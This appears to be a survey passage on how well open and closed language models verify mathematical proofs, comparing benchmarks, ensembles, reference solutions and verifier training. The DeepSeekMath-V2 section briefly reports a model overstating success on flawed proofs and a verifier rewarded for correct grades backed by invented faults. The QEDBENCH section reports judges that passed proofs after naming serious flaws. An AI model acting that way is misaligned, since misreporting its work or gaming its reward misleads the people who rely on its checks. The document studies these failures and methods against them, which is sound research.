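Combining different models is less promising, at least for choosing between proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the scores of several judges to pick the best of eight proofs and generally did no better than with the best single judge.

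### Twelve calls against one

Naik and colleagues conclude that frontier models are not essential for checking proofs. Their results support this for users who can make twelve calls to a small model and want accuracy close to that of a single closed-model call. The results are weaker evidence that open and closed models have equal ability, because the comparison uses the ensemble for the open models and only one prompt for the closed models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini might also improve with twelve calls and prompts chosen to correct their mistakes.

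Even with this advantage, the open models did not catch up on every measure. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120B with the ensemble missed 14% of the flawed proofs, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort, while GPT-5.2 at high effort missed 5%. The paper calls 14% "well below" 5%, which must be a mistake. With the ensemble, gpt-oss-120B also rejected 14% of the sound proofs, the lowest false-alarm rate of any model in the comparison. GPT-5.2 therefore caught more errors but rejected more sound proofs.

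Researchers already check proofs by calling a closed model several times. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, uses three separate GPT-5.5 calls to judge each proof without a reference solution, and at least two must accept it. An author reviewed ten accepted proofs and found them all correct, which is encouraging, but the review did not measure how many correct proofs the judges rejected.

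Huang and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, though with older models. They gave an open and a closed model the same extra checks on 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, again without a reference solution. One method checks the whole proof twelve times and rejects it if any check finds an error. The other, progressive checking, checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, stopping at the first error it finds, so it needs at most seven checks.

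| Method | GPT-5-mini (closed), balanced F1 | Cost per proof | Qwen3-30B-A3B (open), balanced F1 | Cost per proof | Closed lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single check | 78 | $0.0060 | 52 | $0.0013 | 26 |
| Twelve checks | 87 | $0.0714 | 77 | $0.0175 | 10 |
| Progressive checking | 85 | $0.0143 | 79 | $0.0049 | 6 |

Both models improved with extra checks, but Qwen, the open one, gained much more. With extra checks for Qwen alone, the two would have looked about equal, at 77 or 79 for Qwen and 78 for GPT-5-mini. When both had the same checks, GPT-5-mini still led by 6 to 10 points. This supports a weaker version of Naik and colleagues' explanation, in which unused ability accounts for much, but not all, of the gap.

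The savings also depend on the method. Twelve checks by Qwen cost almost three times as much as a single check by GPT-5-mini and scored about the same. Progressive checking by Qwen cost slightly less than that single check, but took 31 seconds per proof instead of 6.

Better detection doesn't help if a model can't tell real errors from imaginary ones. Huang and colleagues reviewed rejections that contradicted the human grades. Almost all of Qwen's were nonsense, but only 4 of GPT-5-mini's 20 were, and 10 pointed to critical errors that the graders had missed. The true gap under equal checking may therefore be wider than 6 to 10 points.

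Extra calls also don't remove every closed-model mistake. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 flawed attempts by gpt-oss-120B at two hard olympiad problems. It accepted seven, and taking the majority of five judgements did not help. Repeated checks with the same prompt evidently miss some errors, even when the checker is stronger than the model that wrote the proof.

### Whether the result will carry over

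Naik and colleagues report that the ensemble helped across models and on all three sets of proofs, which is evidence that the prompts are not merely fitted to one model's quirks. But all three sets consist of competition proofs, and the prompts place special emphasis on number theory, so there is less reason to expect the same gains on research mathematics or on arguments in other fields.

High scores on graded proofs can also come from superficial patterns. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this on another collection, the Open Proof Corpus, with a rule that accepts a proof only if it contains three hyphens in a row and the problem does not contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1, because models often failed at geometry and OpenAI's reasoning models often separated sections with hyphens. ProofArena has a related problem, since Gemini models wrote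 most of its sound proofs. A verifier that favours Gemini's style could do well there without checking the mathematics, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two closed verifiers.

An ensemble with separate standards for geometry and number theory could also pick up such patterns. Naik and colleagues' results agree across three sets, which makes this less likely to explain the whole gain. A new set of proofs, graded after the prompts were fixed, would be a stronger test.

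Later studies have mostly extended the question rather than repeated the experiment. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) compares 20 open and closed graders, many of them both with and without a marking scheme. The small open-weight Prometheus models did not produce usable scores without one. Grayzel presents his study as a counterpart to Naik and colleagues' and finds that the accuracy gap disappears when the judge has a reference solution. This may be because the reference leaves a small model with less to work out itself.

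## Proof grading with a reference solution

Without a reference solution, a verifier must work out on its own what a proof of the statement needs and whether each claim is true. A reference lets it check the submitted proof for a counterpart to each important step. For example, if the reference treats a special case separately and the submitted proof never mentions that case, comparing the two reveals a possible gap.

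A verifier with a reference solution still has to judge part of the proof on its own. The submitted proof may take a different route, so that few of its steps have a counterpart in the reference. Even if the route is the same, the verifier has to decide whether each step follows from the ones before it. The method also requires someone to already have a correct proof, so it can't be used for new results.

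### Cheap open models against expensive closed ones

IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 attempts at 30 olympiad problems, each with a reference solution and a human grade from 0 to 7. Grayzel used one random sample of 200 attempts to choose three cheap open-weight judges, and another to compare them with two closed models. Every judge received the problem, the reference solution, the attempt and general grading instructions, but not the marking scheme for that problem. Each had to give a grade of 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

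In the table, agreement is the share of attempts on which the judge and the human graders made the same pass/fail decision. The catch and pass rates are calculated from the published scores.

| Judge | Type | Agreement | Catch rate | Pass rate | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | open | 87.5 | 86.0 | 91.2 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | open | 86.0 | 88.8 | 78.9 | $0.70 |
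| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 85.5 | 82.5 | 93.0 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | closed | 84.0 | 81.8 | 89.5 | $28.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default effort | closed | 84.0 | 79.7 | 94.7 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | open | 79.5 | 74.8 | 91.2 | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | | 71.5 | 100 | 0 | $0 |

The closed models led on Hard2Verify and in Naik and colleagues' study because they caught more errors. Here, gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both caught more errors than either closed model.

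Grayzel used a non-inferiority test to check whether the data rule out the open model trailing the closed one by more than 5 points. Finding no significant difference would not show that two judges are equally good, because a small sample can hide a real gap. He calculated a 90% interval for the open model's agreement minus the closed model's, and the open model passes if the whole interval lies above −5. gpt-oss-120B was 2.0 points ahead of Opus, with an interval from −2.0 to +6.0, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 0.5 points ahead, with an interval from −3.5 to +4.5. Both also passed against Gemini.

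The headline figure for gpt-oss-120B is higher than its average over repeated runs. Grayzel ran the open models three more times, and gpt-oss-120B's agreement was 86.3, 82.9 and 83.5, for a mean of 85.1 over all four runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's four-run mean was 88.1, which is higher than its headline figure. Using the four-run mean, gpt-oss-120B was 0.5 points behind Opus, and the interval for the difference ran from −4.3 to +3.4 after Grayzel accounted for multiple attempts at the same problem. It still passes the test, but the data are compatible with a deficit of 4 points. Grayzel ran the closed models only once, so it is unknown whether their scores were unusually high or low.

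DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a different weakness, which is rejecting sound proofs. It rejected 12 of the 57, while Opus rejected 4. This lowers its agreement only slightly because 143 of the 200 attempts were flawed, which favours a strict judge. In balanced accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 83.9, compared with 87.7 for Opus and 88.6 for gpt-oss-120B. The difference in pass rate comes from only eight proofs, so it could easily be chance, but "no worse than the closed models" is a safer claim about agreement on this mix of proofs than about checking in general.

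### What the savings depend on

The models differ much more clearly in cost than in accuracy. Grading one proof cost $0.0016 with gpt-oss-120B and $0.162 with Opus, about 100 times as much. Gemini at its default setting cost about 22 times as much as gpt-oss-120B. At high effort, Gemini used about four times as many reasoning tokens as at the default and cost four times as much, but agreement stayed at 84.0.

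These are May 2026 prices from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosting companies. Other hosts may charge different prices for the open models. Grayzel let OpenRouter choose the host for each request and suspects that this caused some of the variation between runs.

The open judges are cheap enough to grade each proof more than once. Running one of them three times, or all three once, cost between $0.96 and $2.13 for 200 proofs, still at most a third of the cost of a single pass with default Gemini.

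Minimal effort is a poor choice for gpt-oss-120B, however. On the first sample, the model's agreement rose from 72% at that setting to 84% at the highest. Marking every proof there as failed would have given 68.5% agreement, so the model was barely useful at minimal effort, even with a reference solution.

### Where the closed models kept a lead

Gemma-4-31B was clearly worse than the closed models on the test sample. It trailed Opus by 6.0 points (interval 3.0 to 9.5) because it accepted a quarter of the flawed proofs. But when Grayzel repeated the experiment on the 435 proofs of ProofBench, again with references, Gemma had the highest agreement of the three open models, at 90.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted only 61% of the sound proofs there. A ranking of judges on one set of proofs may therefore not hold on another. Grayzel did not run the closed models on ProofBench, so we don't know whether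 Gemma caught up with them.

The closed models were also better at ranking proofs by quality. Grayzel measured this by rank correlation with the human grades, which is 1 when the judge and the humans agree on the order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The closed models reached 0.70 to 0.72 and the open ones 0.62 to 0.68. This could matter for selecting the best of several proofs rather than accepting or rejecting each one. But the three open models reached 0.70 to 0.74 on the full benchmark, which the closed models did not grade, so the lead may be due to chance in the smaller sample.

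Combining the three open judges mostly changed the kind of mistake they made. On all 1,000 attempts, a majority vote caught 83.8% of the flawed proofs and passed 91.2% of the sound ones. Requiring all three judges to accept a proof caught 93.2% of the flawed ones but passed 77.7% of the sound ones. Grayzel predicted that this unanimous rule would have the highest agreement on the 600 attempts he had not yet used, but it tied with the majority vote at 87.3%. The unanimous rule therefore suits someone who considers accepting a flawed proof worse than rejecting a sound one.

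Even the unanimous rule accepted 45 proofs that the human graders had failed, about one in seven of all the proofs it accepted. The graders had given 32 of the 45 a 4 or 5, close to a pass. The judges could not choose those grades, so they had to give a mostly correct proof either a 1 or a 6.

### How much of this is due to the reference

Grayzel credits the reference solution with closing the gap that Naik and colleagues found. This fits the results, but he gave every judge the reference in every run, so his experiment can't measure the effect of the reference.

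The two studies also use different pass marks and have only two models in common, gpt-oss-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grayzel ran gpt-oss-120B at its highest effort, unlike Naik and colleagues in their main results. This difference could explain a good part of the missing gap, since effort alone moved gpt-oss-120B by 12 points in Grayzel's first sample.

Results for gpt-oss-120B on ProofBench allow a rough comparison. Mahdavi and colleagues tested the model without a reference on 429 of these proofs, using the same pass mark. The rates for Grayzel's run are calculated from his published scores.

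| gpt-oss-120B on ProofBench | Catch rate | Pass rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference, milder prompt, majority of five answers | 92.1 | 78.5 | 85.3 |
| With reference, one answer | 88.9 | 86.2 | 87.5 |

The difference is only about 2 points, and it comes from accepting more sound proofs rather than catching more errors. The prompts also differ, which could explain such a shift.

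On IMO-GradingBench, the ensemble of twelve calls without a reference missed 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the sound ones. One call with a reference missed 18% and rejected 11% on the full benchmark. The pass marks differ, but the overall error rates are close enough to suggest that a reference can replace most of the extra calls. Neither comparison shows that a reference helps open models more than closed ones, which would have to be true for Grayzel's explanation to hold.

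### The same solutions graded both ways

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* comes closer to a direct test. Researchers at Huawei and two Hong Kong universities took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors designed to lower the score by a certain number of points. Their benchmark, Trojan-Bench, has 48 solutions, which two experts graded from 0 to 7. Models then graded each solution twice, once with a reference solution and a marking scheme and once with neither.

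The study measures agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij}=\frac{(i-j)^2}{49}$$

*O* counts how often the expert gave grade *i* and the model gave grade *j*. *E* is the count to expect if the two sets of grades were unrelated but each grader used every grade as often as before. A disagreement of one point has a weight of 1/49, and one of seven points has a weight of 1. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The same quantity can be written in terms of the two sets of grades, *x* and *y*:

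$$\kappa_w = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(y)+(\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

The last term in the denominator lowers a model's score if its grades are too high on average, even if it ranks the solutions correctly.

Agreement between the two experts was 0.76. The table covers every model that graded the solutions both ways. Where the study tested two versions of a model, the table shows the reasoning version. "Materials" means the reference solution and the marking scheme together. The last two columns use the most common of 16 grades.

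| Model | Type | One grade, with materials | One grade, without | 16 grades, with materials | 16 grades, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | open | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | open | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | open | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | open | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
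| GPT-5 | closed | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5-mini | closed | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | closed | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

(The study's main results give DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.59 rather than 0.64 for a single grade with materials. It is ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview either way.)

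Averaging the 16 grades raised the best scores slightly, to 0.69 with the materials and 0.53 without. No model matched the experts under any method.

The best open and closed models were level in both conditions. The group averages were nearly equal without the materials but differed with them, which is not what Grayzel's explanation predicts. Using the most common of 16 grades, the closed models, excluding the much older GPT-4o, averaged 0.42 without the materials and 0.54 with them. The open models averaged 0.41 and 0.38. Their average fell because the materials made Qwen3.5-27B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-8B worse, although they helped both DeepSeek models.

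These three models became too generous when given the materials. On average, Kimi-K2.5 graded a point too low without them and more than two points too high with them. Qwen3.5-27B went from 0.3 points too low to 1.8 too high. The researchers suggest that a marking scheme can lead small models to look for text that resembles each item and award most of the points. GPT-5-mini also became more generous, so the problem isn't limited to open models.

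The test's design may have made this worse. Each flawed solution is an edited copy of a correct one, so most of it should match the reference closely, and a grader that looks for overall similarity will give it high marks. Attempts models write from scratch, like those on ProofBench, are less likely to resemble the reference so closely.

Because the study removed the reference and the marking scheme together, it can't show which of them caused the harm. Grayzel withheld the marking schemes, so his judges may have avoided the problem. The sample is also small, with 48 solutions to six problems, so differences of around 0.1 between individual models mean little.

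The models scored higher with a different grading method, so their low scores did not reflect a fixed limit on what they could do. In this method, the model first argues for each possible grade and then repeatedly judges those arguments, using more of its calls on the promising grades. Compared with taking the most common of 16 grades, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 0.30 to 0.57 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 0.45 to 0.63, which reduced the closed model's lead from 0.15 to 0.06. Kimi-K2.5 improved only from 0.28 to 0.35.

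Reasoning before grading mattered more than the type of model. With the materials and 16 grades, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.65 and the ordinary version scored 0.29.

### University-level proofs with a detailed rubric

A verifier can also work from a rubric instead of a complete reference proof. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had seven models grade more than 1,300 proofs of 272 problems from ten areas of university mathematics. For each problem, the models received a rubric describing the steps of a good proof and the mistakes that should lose marks. Some rubrics were detailed enough to outline a solution. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the same proofs.

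Two of the judges, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, have open weights. Qwen 2.5 Max is closed, although its developer, Alibaba, publishes the weights of many other models. In the table, a pass is a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. The scores are based on the stricter of two rubrics, which penalises the use of advanced theorems that a student on the course could not assume.

| Judge | Type | Catch rate | Pass rate | Balanced accuracy |
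|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | closed | 65.6 | 89.0 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 58.9 | 92.3 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 58.5 | 92.1 | 75.3 |
| Grok 4 | closed | 60.6 | 89.9 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open | 64.9 | 83.9 | 74.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | closed | 40.5 | 93.7 | 67.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open | 27.9 | 96.6 | 62.3 |

DeepSeek-V3 was within 3 points of the best closed model and 12 points ahead of the other open one. It caught almost as many flawed proofs as GPT-5.2 Pro but rejected more of the sound ones. Some of those rejections may have been correct under its instructions, because the human experts graded with a more permissive rubric. With that rubric, DeepSeek-V3 passed more of the sound proofs and caught fewer of the flawed ones, leaving its balanced accuracy almost unchanged at 74.1.

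Gonzalez and colleagues also name DeepSeek-V3 as the judge whose overall pass rate was closest to the experts': it passed 72.2% of the proofs, and they passed 67.7%. The model was less accurate than these similar rates suggest. It accepted about 40% of the flawed proofs and rejected about 12% of the sound ones, and the two kinds of error partly cancelled out in the total.

Llama 4 Maverick accepted almost three-quarters of the flawed proofs with either rubric. Its scores and those of Qwen 2.5 Max also rose slightly with the density of mathematical notation, while GPT-5.2 Pro's scores showed no significant link. But when a system had failed to produce a proof and returned only the problem and an error message, GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave it 0.25 or 0.5, where the experts gave 0.

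The procedure may have put both open models at a disadvantage, because the judges had to return a score before explaining it, and neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Llama 4 Maverick reasons at length before it answers. Writing a critique first might have helped them, though probably not enough to correct their leniency. In additional runs that allowed a written analysis, Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges often described a serious flaw and then passed the proof anyway.

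## Training open models to verify

Open reasoning models may be weak checkers because their training rewards right answers rather than sound arguments. If only the final answer counts, a lucky solution earns the same reward as a valid one, and the model gets no reward for telling them apart. Wu and colleagues found that most open reasoning models accepted sound solutions but struggled to locate errors in flawed ones. They suggest that this weakness was "possibly inherited from training solely on verifiable outcomes". *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports that models trained this way often approve proofs with obvious logical flaws.

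Training data selected by final answer contains bad arguments. Wu and colleagues ran their own trained verifier eight times on each of 674,000 mathematics solutions in a widely used set whose makers had checked only the answers. The verifier reported an error in at least six of the eight runs for 53,700 solutions. Experts read 50 of those and agreed that 44 contained errors, which implies that at least 7% of the set has faulty reasoning.

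This explanation of the gap is incomplete, because closed developers probably use the same kind of reward and don't disclose whether they also train their models to check reasoning. Outsiders can test whether such training would narrow the gap by training an open model to check and measuring how close it comes to the closed models. The experiment in which Qwen3-4B got better at finding answers but not at checking proofs fits the explanation, but it shows only that training on answers isn't enough to improve checking.

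### Labels that measure promise

PRM800K, the best-known set of human-labelled solutions, contains about 800,000 step labels, and its annotators stopped at the first error in each solution. Gan and colleagues describe two cheaper ways to get labels. A strong model can judge each step, or a model can finish the partial solution several times to see whether it reaches the right answer, as in Math-Shepherd.

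The second method measures how promising a position is, which is different from whether the last step was correct. Suppose a continuation from a certain point reaches the right answer with probability *r*, and a step counts as good if at least one of *n* continuations succeeds. The chance of a good label is then

$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

If a model recovers from a false step in only 10% of its attempts, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds and the step gets a good label. On a hard problem where the model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, there is a 66% chance that all eight fail and a sound step gets a bad label. A stronger model recovers from more false steps, so more of them get good labels.

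*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the January 2025 paper behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, dealt with this by keeping only the examples on which the two automatic methods agreed. The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 17 points higher on ProcessBench than one of the same size trained on the human labels of PRM800K. This shows that a filter can remove much of the noise, but not that machine labels are better than human ones, because the training problems were different too. The filter can't help with proofs because they have no final answer.

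Gan and colleagues use final answers more cautiously. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for every step: α, the chance that the step breaks a valid argument, and β, the chance that it repairs a broken one. If *p* is the probability that the argument is valid, each step updates it by

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

The final answer labels only the last value of *p*. The model can therefore mark a step as false even when the final answer is right, since a later step may have repaired the error. The main gains over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM were 5.6% in guided search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. Both uses benefit from judging how promising a partial solution is, so the gains are only weak evidence that the model finds more errors.

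### How OPV learns from experts

Wu and colleagues trained their verifier, OPV, on expert labels instead of automatic ones. OPV has 32 billion parameters and is built on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight reasoning model.

OPV doesn't read a reasoning model's raw output, which is full of false starts and abandoned ideas. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, first rewrites it as a short series of steps that keeps every calculation and case. OPV then names the first wrong step, or says that there is none, and explains why. The shorter text is easier for both models and people to check. The risk is that a summary leaves out something the original contained. Two of the 50 flagged solutions that experts reviewed were correct, and only their summaries had gaps. (Those summaries came with the data set and not from DeepSeek-V3.)

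The team collected labels in rounds. In each round, the current verifier checked every unlabelled solution several times, and the team measured how often it gave its most common answer. About 80% of the solutions sent to experts were those for which the verifier's answers were least consistent. The other 20% had consistent answers and were included because a verifier can be consistently wrong.

Three experts read each solution alongside a reference solution. A label counted only if all three found the solution sound, or if at least two placed an error within two steps of each other. The experts ignored small flaws that two or three sentences could fix.

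An expert's label says where the error is but doesn't show how to find it. To get examples of complete checks, the team had the current verifier and several other open models check the labelled solutions, and kept the checks that named the same step as the experts. OPV trained on these. The last stage was reinforcement learning with a reward of −1 for a wrong verdict on whether the solution contains an error, and otherwise

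$$\lambda^{d}, \qquad 0<\lambda<1,$$

where *d* is the distance in steps between the verifier's answer and the experts'. With λ = 0.5, for example, an answer two steps away would earn 0.25. A verifier that approved everything would lose a point on every flawed solution, which discourages the most common failing of weak verifiers.

The team had labels for over 40,000 solutions and kept about 2,200 of them for OPV-Bench. The table gives results without the final answer, using the most common of eight verdicts. The OPV-Bench rates require the exact step and are calculated from the published scores.

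| Model | OPV-Bench catch rate | OPV-Bench pass rate | OPV-Bench balanced F1 | ProcessBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV | 62 | 81 | 70 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 43 | 79 | 55 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 41 | 74 | 53 | 84.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 35 | 78 | 48 | 83.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, before training | 30 | 93 | 45 | 75.8 |

On OPV-Bench, training doubled the share of errors the model located. It also made the model stricter, and the pass rate fell by 11 points. OPV beat much larger models by a wide margin.

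All three large models beat OPV on ProcessBench. OPV's accuracy there was 5.1 points higher than its starting model's, half the 10.2-point gain on OPV-Bench. Part of OPV's lead on OPV-Bench probably comes from familiarity, since its training solutions went through the same summariser and grading rules as the test. Experts partly follow convention when they decide which gaps in a solution are small enough to forgive, and the other models had no chance to learn that convention.

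Adding labels raised accuracy more than the final stage of training did. After the first round, accuracy on OPV-Bench was 60.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.7%, so stopping there would have made the training look like a failure. Accuracy rose to 64.4% after the second round, about 69% after the third, and 71.9% after reinforcement learning.

The comparison provides little evidence about closed models. Wu and colleagues tested none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. They call Qwen3-Max-Preview open-source, but Alibaba seems to have offered it only as a service, which would make it the only closed model in the table.

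OPV also helps to choose between answers. On the 2025 AIME, an American competition with numerical answers, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 55.2% with one attempt. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 66.6%, and using OPV to check each attempt 64 times raised it to 73.3%. The verifier therefore contributed less than 7 of the 18 points gained.

### Paying only for real faults

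When training labels give only a proof's grade, a verifier can be rewarded for the right grade even if its reason is wrong. Suppose a proof deserves a 0 because its third step is false. A verifier that gives a 0 after inventing a fault in the first step gets the same reward as one that finds the false step.

The DeepSeek team met this problem when it trained the verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. It took 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests, had one of its own models write proofs, and asked experts to grade a sample. A complete proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier wrote an analysis followed by a grade *s′*, and its reward for the grade was

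$$R_{\text{score}} = 1-|s'-s|,$$

where *s* is the experts' grade. To close the loophole, the team had experts grade the analyses themselves, on whether the faults they reported were real and justified the score. It trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to imitate those judgements. The verifier's new reward was a product:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

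*R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, the reward is 0 if the meta-verifier scores the analysis 0, even when the grade is correct.

The average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed equally accurate. But the verifier was trained to score well with the same meta-verifier that measured this gain, so an expert might not confirm all of it.

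The second check also let the team label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews every fault the verifier reports. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a 1. If the result is unclear, the team discards the proof or asks an expert. This procedure completely replaced human graders in the last two rounds of training. The team says that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but gives no figure.

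DeepSeek then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs and grades its own work. The proof counted for 76% of the model's reward and the self-assessment for 24%. The model could therefore earn some reward by admitting that a proof had failed, but none by presenting a worthless proof as perfect. DeepSeek added the self-assessment because the model, when asked to write and assess a proof in one go, tended to claim success even where the separate verifier easily found flaws.

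DeepSeek compared its model with closed models at writing proofs, not at checking them. On 91 of DeepSeek's own problems, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics. But DeepSeek's verifier judged the proofs, and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to satisfy it. The model's 2024 Putnam score is better evidence because experts graded the proofs. Using a very large search, the model scored 118 of 120 points, and its proof for every problem it fully solved had passed all 64 of its own checks. A verifier that readily approved flawed proofs could hardly have guided that search. But the score doesn't measure how often the verifier catches flawed proofs, so we can't compare it with GPT-5's catch rate or tell whether training closed the gap in checking.

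### Labels from a proof assistant

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues make the direct comparison that DeepSeek's paper lacks. Their labels come from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language.

For each theorem, a Claude model wrote a proof in a single attempt and paired every sentence with a line of Lean. It was not asked to make mistakes, and it couldn't correct the ones it made because it got no feedback from Lean. Every step before the first one whose Lean line failed was labeled "correct", and that step and all later ones were labeled "incorrect". The verifier was trained on the labeled sentences without the Lean code.

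A line of Lean can fail even when the mathematics is right, for example because it calls a theorem in the wrong form. A language model therefore sorted the failures into mathematical and formal ones. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed a sample without seeing the labels and judged 77 to 93% of the steps with formal failures to be sound, and the team removed those proofs. The remaining labels are noisy, since Opus judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound in each of the two largest classes of supposed mathematical errors.

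The reward discourages the verifier from giving every step the same verdict. On a proof that contains an error, 70% of the reward depends on the share of sound steps accepted multiplied by the share of flawed steps caught, and the other 30% depends on whether the overall verdict is correct. If the last two of six steps are flawed and the verifier flags only the last, it earns 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. If it approves every step, it earns 0 because it catches no flawed steps and gets the overall verdict wrong.

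The team trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on 10,264 of these proofs and another, for the same number of updates, on PRM800K. LeanPRM-Bench is a set of 200 proofs made the same way as the training data, and a verifier scores on a proof only if it labels every step correctly. The other columns give balanced accuracy for Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, balanced F1 for ProcessBench, and the share of first errors found for PRMBench. The last row gives the range for four closed models: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and GPT-5.6 Sol.

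| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 74.3 | 42.5 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 83.0 | 43.3 |
| Trained on Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 74.9 | 47.4 |
| Four closed models | 71.7–80.3 | 81.0–86.0 | 80.7–85.4 | 79.8–84.9 | 47.1–48.6 |

Each trained verifier did best on material that resembled its training data. Lean labels added 26.5 points on LeanPRM-Bench but 0.6 on ProcessBench. PRM800K added 8.7 points on ProcessBench, whose short solutions are much like its own, and only 3.2 on olympiad proofs. (Much of the gain on Hard2Verify may come from learning the answer format, so the IMO-GradingBench column is a safer guide for proofs.)

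The labelling rules also differ. Lean rejects any step without a complete justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. A verifier that has learned one standard well can therefore lose marks under the other.

The 4-billion-parameter verifier nearly matches the closed models on LeanPRM-Bench and PRMBench, but trails them by 14 to 19 points on IMO-GradingBench, which has human grades. A longer training run with a different mix of data raised its IMO-GradingBench score to 71.8 and reached 79.0 on Hard2Verify, within 2 points of Opus 5, but its ProcessBench score fell to 72.6.

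Using a larger model of the same family barely helped. The trained 8-billion-parameter version scored 75.0 on LeanPRM-Bench, against 74.7 for the smaller one. On ProcessBench and PRMBench, where it had started with higher scores, its scores after training were almost unchanged.

The gain was also small in practice. The 4-billion-parameter verifier, choosing among 16 proofs of the same olympiad problem, picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice. The verifier trained on PRM800K did so only 33.2% of the time, because it accepted about 79% of the proofs when only 30% were correct.

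### Familiar problems and new ones

*AdvancedMathBench*, whose authors include several people who had built OPV, trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open-weight model, as an automatic grader for its 245 university-level problems. The training data began with about 2,000 expert-labelled proofs. The team had picked proofs that were hard to judge, so most were flawed, and a model trained on them alone would have learned to reject too many proofs. They therefore repaired some of the flawed proofs with the experts' corrections and added about 1,200 proofs that strong models, including GPT-5.5, accepted as valid.

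In training, gpt-oss-120B set the reward by comparing the verifier's explanations with the experts'. The finished system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. It reached an F1 of 82.1 on held-out proofs, which the team describes as substantially better than GPT-5.5 at its highest setting. Before training, the same open model scored 55.0 on the main test set, where GPT-5.5 scored 76.0.

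An open model therefore probably outperformed a leading closed one here, but under favourable conditions. The verifier was trained on proofs for the benchmark's own problems, so it had likely learned the typical mistakes on each problem before it was tested on new attempts. This is fine if the verifier is only used to grade this benchmark, but it makes the result weak evidence of how well the verifier would judge a proof of an unfamiliar theorem. The eight checks also account for an unknown part of the lead.

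A similar effect may explain the uneven results of GPRM, the PRM that also reads the steps after the one it judges. Zhang and colleagues first trained it on solutions with particular kinds of errors inserted, along with a stronger model's analysis of each step. Its larger version beat o1-mini on PRMBench, which also uses inserted errors, but trailed it by 12 points on the natural errors in ProcessBench.

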